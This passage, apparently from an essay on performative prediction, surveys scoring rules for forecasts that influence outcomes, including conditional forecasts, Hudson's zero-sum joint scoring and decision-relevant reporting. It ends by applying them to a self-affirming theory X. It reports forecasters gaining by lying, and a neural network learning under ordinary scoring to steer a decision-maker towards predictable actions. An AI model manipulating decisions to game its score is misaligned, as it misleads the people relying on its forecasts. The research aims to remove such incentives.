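Stable forecasts can also be very inaccurate. Perdomo considers an event whose probability is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 1/2, and 0.01 below it otherwise. No single forecast is a fixed point, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 1/2 and a number just above it will be right on average. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts of this kind however people react, as long as outcomes are bounded. But the expected penalty in this example is about 0.25, the worst possible, whereas always forecasting 0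 or always forecasting 1 would reduce it to 0.01.

Randomising also helps only if nobody distinguishes between nearly equal forecasts. If Alice's boss promotes her exactly when the published forecast of her promotion is below 1/2, a forecaster could choose at random between 0.499 and 0.5. Alice would be promoted about half the time, but anyone who checked the two forecasts separately would see that she is always promoted after 0.499 and never after 0.5.

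Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, remove the incentive more directly by penalizing the forecaster only for the gap between p and f(p). Nobody can observe f(p), but one can estimate the squared gap from repeated outcomes under the same forecast. With two outcomes, each recorded as 1 or 0, their estimate amounts to the product of the two errors, and its average is (p − f(p))². In the first example, only a forecast of 0.375 makes this average 0. The method doesn't work for a one-off event, such as a particular bank's collapse, because there is only one outcome.

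### Forecasts for each possible action

Often a forecast affects the outcome only because someone acts on it. Boeken and colleagues imagine policymakers who impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2. If a large outbreak always occurs without distancing and never occurs with it, any single forecast will be wrong. But the forecaster can predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and that pair of forecasts is correct whatever the policymakers do.

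The forecaster can still influence which action a decision-maker takes. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, the decision-maker wants an event that has a probability of 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is −0.25. If the forecaster lies and says 0.2 for A, the decision-maker chooses B and never discovers the lie, because A is not tried. The forecaster's expected score rises to about −0.19 because B's result is easier to predict.

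### Competing forecasters

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, solves this problem by having at least two forecasters compete. Each gets its own score minus the average score of the others, so the total is always zero. Let q be the event's probability under the chosen action, and let p₁ and p₂ be two forecasters' predictions for that action. Under the quadratic score, the first forecaster's expected result is

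−(p₁ − q)² − q(1 − q) + (p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q) = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The penalty for unpredictability cancels, so neither forecaster benefits any longer from an event that is easier to predict. Since the first forecaster can't change p₂, its result for any given action is a proper score minus a constant.

A forecaster also has to be unable to gain by changing which action is chosen. In Hudson's scheme, the decision-maker takes the most favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action that then looks best. Suppose both forecasters say 0.2 for A in the example above. The decision-maker chooses B, and if both are honest about B, each gets 0. If one of them instead told the truth about A, the decision-maker would choose A and that forecaster would gain (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09 from its rival. So the shared lie is not an *equilibrium*, a situation in which no forecaster can do better by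 changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker chooses the best action and all the forecasters are honest about it. They have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but may have none to be honest about them either. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum.

The proof assumes that the forecasters all know the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium, and that the decision-maker follows a suitable rule. Averaging the forecasts works for two forecasters, but with more, it works only if groups of them can coordinate or the decision-maker randomises a little. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If someone asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecasts can still influence what that person orders.

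The assumption of shared knowledge is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose A has a probability of 0.5 and B has 0.4, but the second forecaster wrongly thinks B has only 0.1. If both report what they believe, the decision-maker chooses A and both get 0. If the first says 0.51 for B, the decision-maker chooses B, and the first forecaster expects 0.09 − 0.0121 = 0.0779. It gains by exaggerating the worse action because it knows more about that action than its rival does. Hudson leaves the theory of forecasters with different information for future work, but tests an approximation by generating two different forecasts from one neural network. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, the competing forecasts became more accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. With ordinary scoring, the network learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable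 actions, and its overall accuracy fell.

### Deciding which outcomes to report

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends joint scoring to the choice of outcomes. In its example, an organisation chooses between keeping its old software and installing an update. Exceeding the target is worth 10, meeting it 9, a minor failure 5 and a major failure 0.

| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected value |
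|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old software | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7.60 |
| Install the update | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 7.45 |

If a forecaster reports only the total probability of failure, and the organisation assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely, the values become 7.10 and 7.825, so the organisation installs the update. The forecasts are honest, but they leave out the distinction between minor and major failures, which matters to the decision.

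No scoring rule can reliably make a single forecaster supply just the distinctions that matter. Such a rule would have to give the top score to the simplest report, because sometimes that report is enough, but the forecaster could then give that report even when it hides something important. Hudson and colleagues instead let a second forecaster add distinctions to the first one's report. Both are scored partly on simplicity, but if the additions change the decision, the first loses more than it could have gained by being brief. In another version, the first can reply with further distinctions that change the decision back. Hudson and colleagues also combine the version without replies with a zero-sum score for the forecasts, so that the forecasters have reason to be complete and to be honest about the chosen action.

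In one experiment, a network learned to reveal an average of about 35 pixels of a handwritten digit, and a second network identified more than 98.5% of the digits from them. In another, language models chose tests to help a judge compare two pieces of code. Prompts describing the new mechanisms led to fewer tests and more accurate judgments than ordinary requests did. Both experiments used the same model for all the forecasters, so they don't show what happens when one forecaster has information that another lacks.

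### Why the remedies do not carry over to X

In all these cases, the forecast causes the outcome. But the agent's answer is linked by entailment to X, the theory that predicts its own affirmation, so the remedies don't work there.

A forecaster can coherently hold the probability of a bank run fixed while it considers other forecasts, because depositors could have behaved the same way after a different forecast. But X could not have been true if the agent had denied it. Conditional forecasts don't solve this problem, because they need an action between the forecast and the outcome, and there is none between the agent's answer and X. Conditioning on the answer gives the probabilities that EDT already uses, which are 0.9 if the agent affirms X and 0 if it denies X.

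Competition doesn't help either. Suppose a rival must also say whether X is true, and the agent gains a point if its own answer is true and loses a point if the rival's answer is true. X predicts only the agent's answer, and L is 90% likely whatever either of them says.

| | The rival affirms X | The rival denies X |
|---|---|---|
| The agent affirms X | 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| The agent denies X | 1 | 0 |

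The agent does best by giving the opposite of its rival's answer. In Hudson's competition, a forecaster can't change the probability of the event under a given action, so it can gain only by being more accurate than its rival. Here the agent can also gain by making its rival's answer false.
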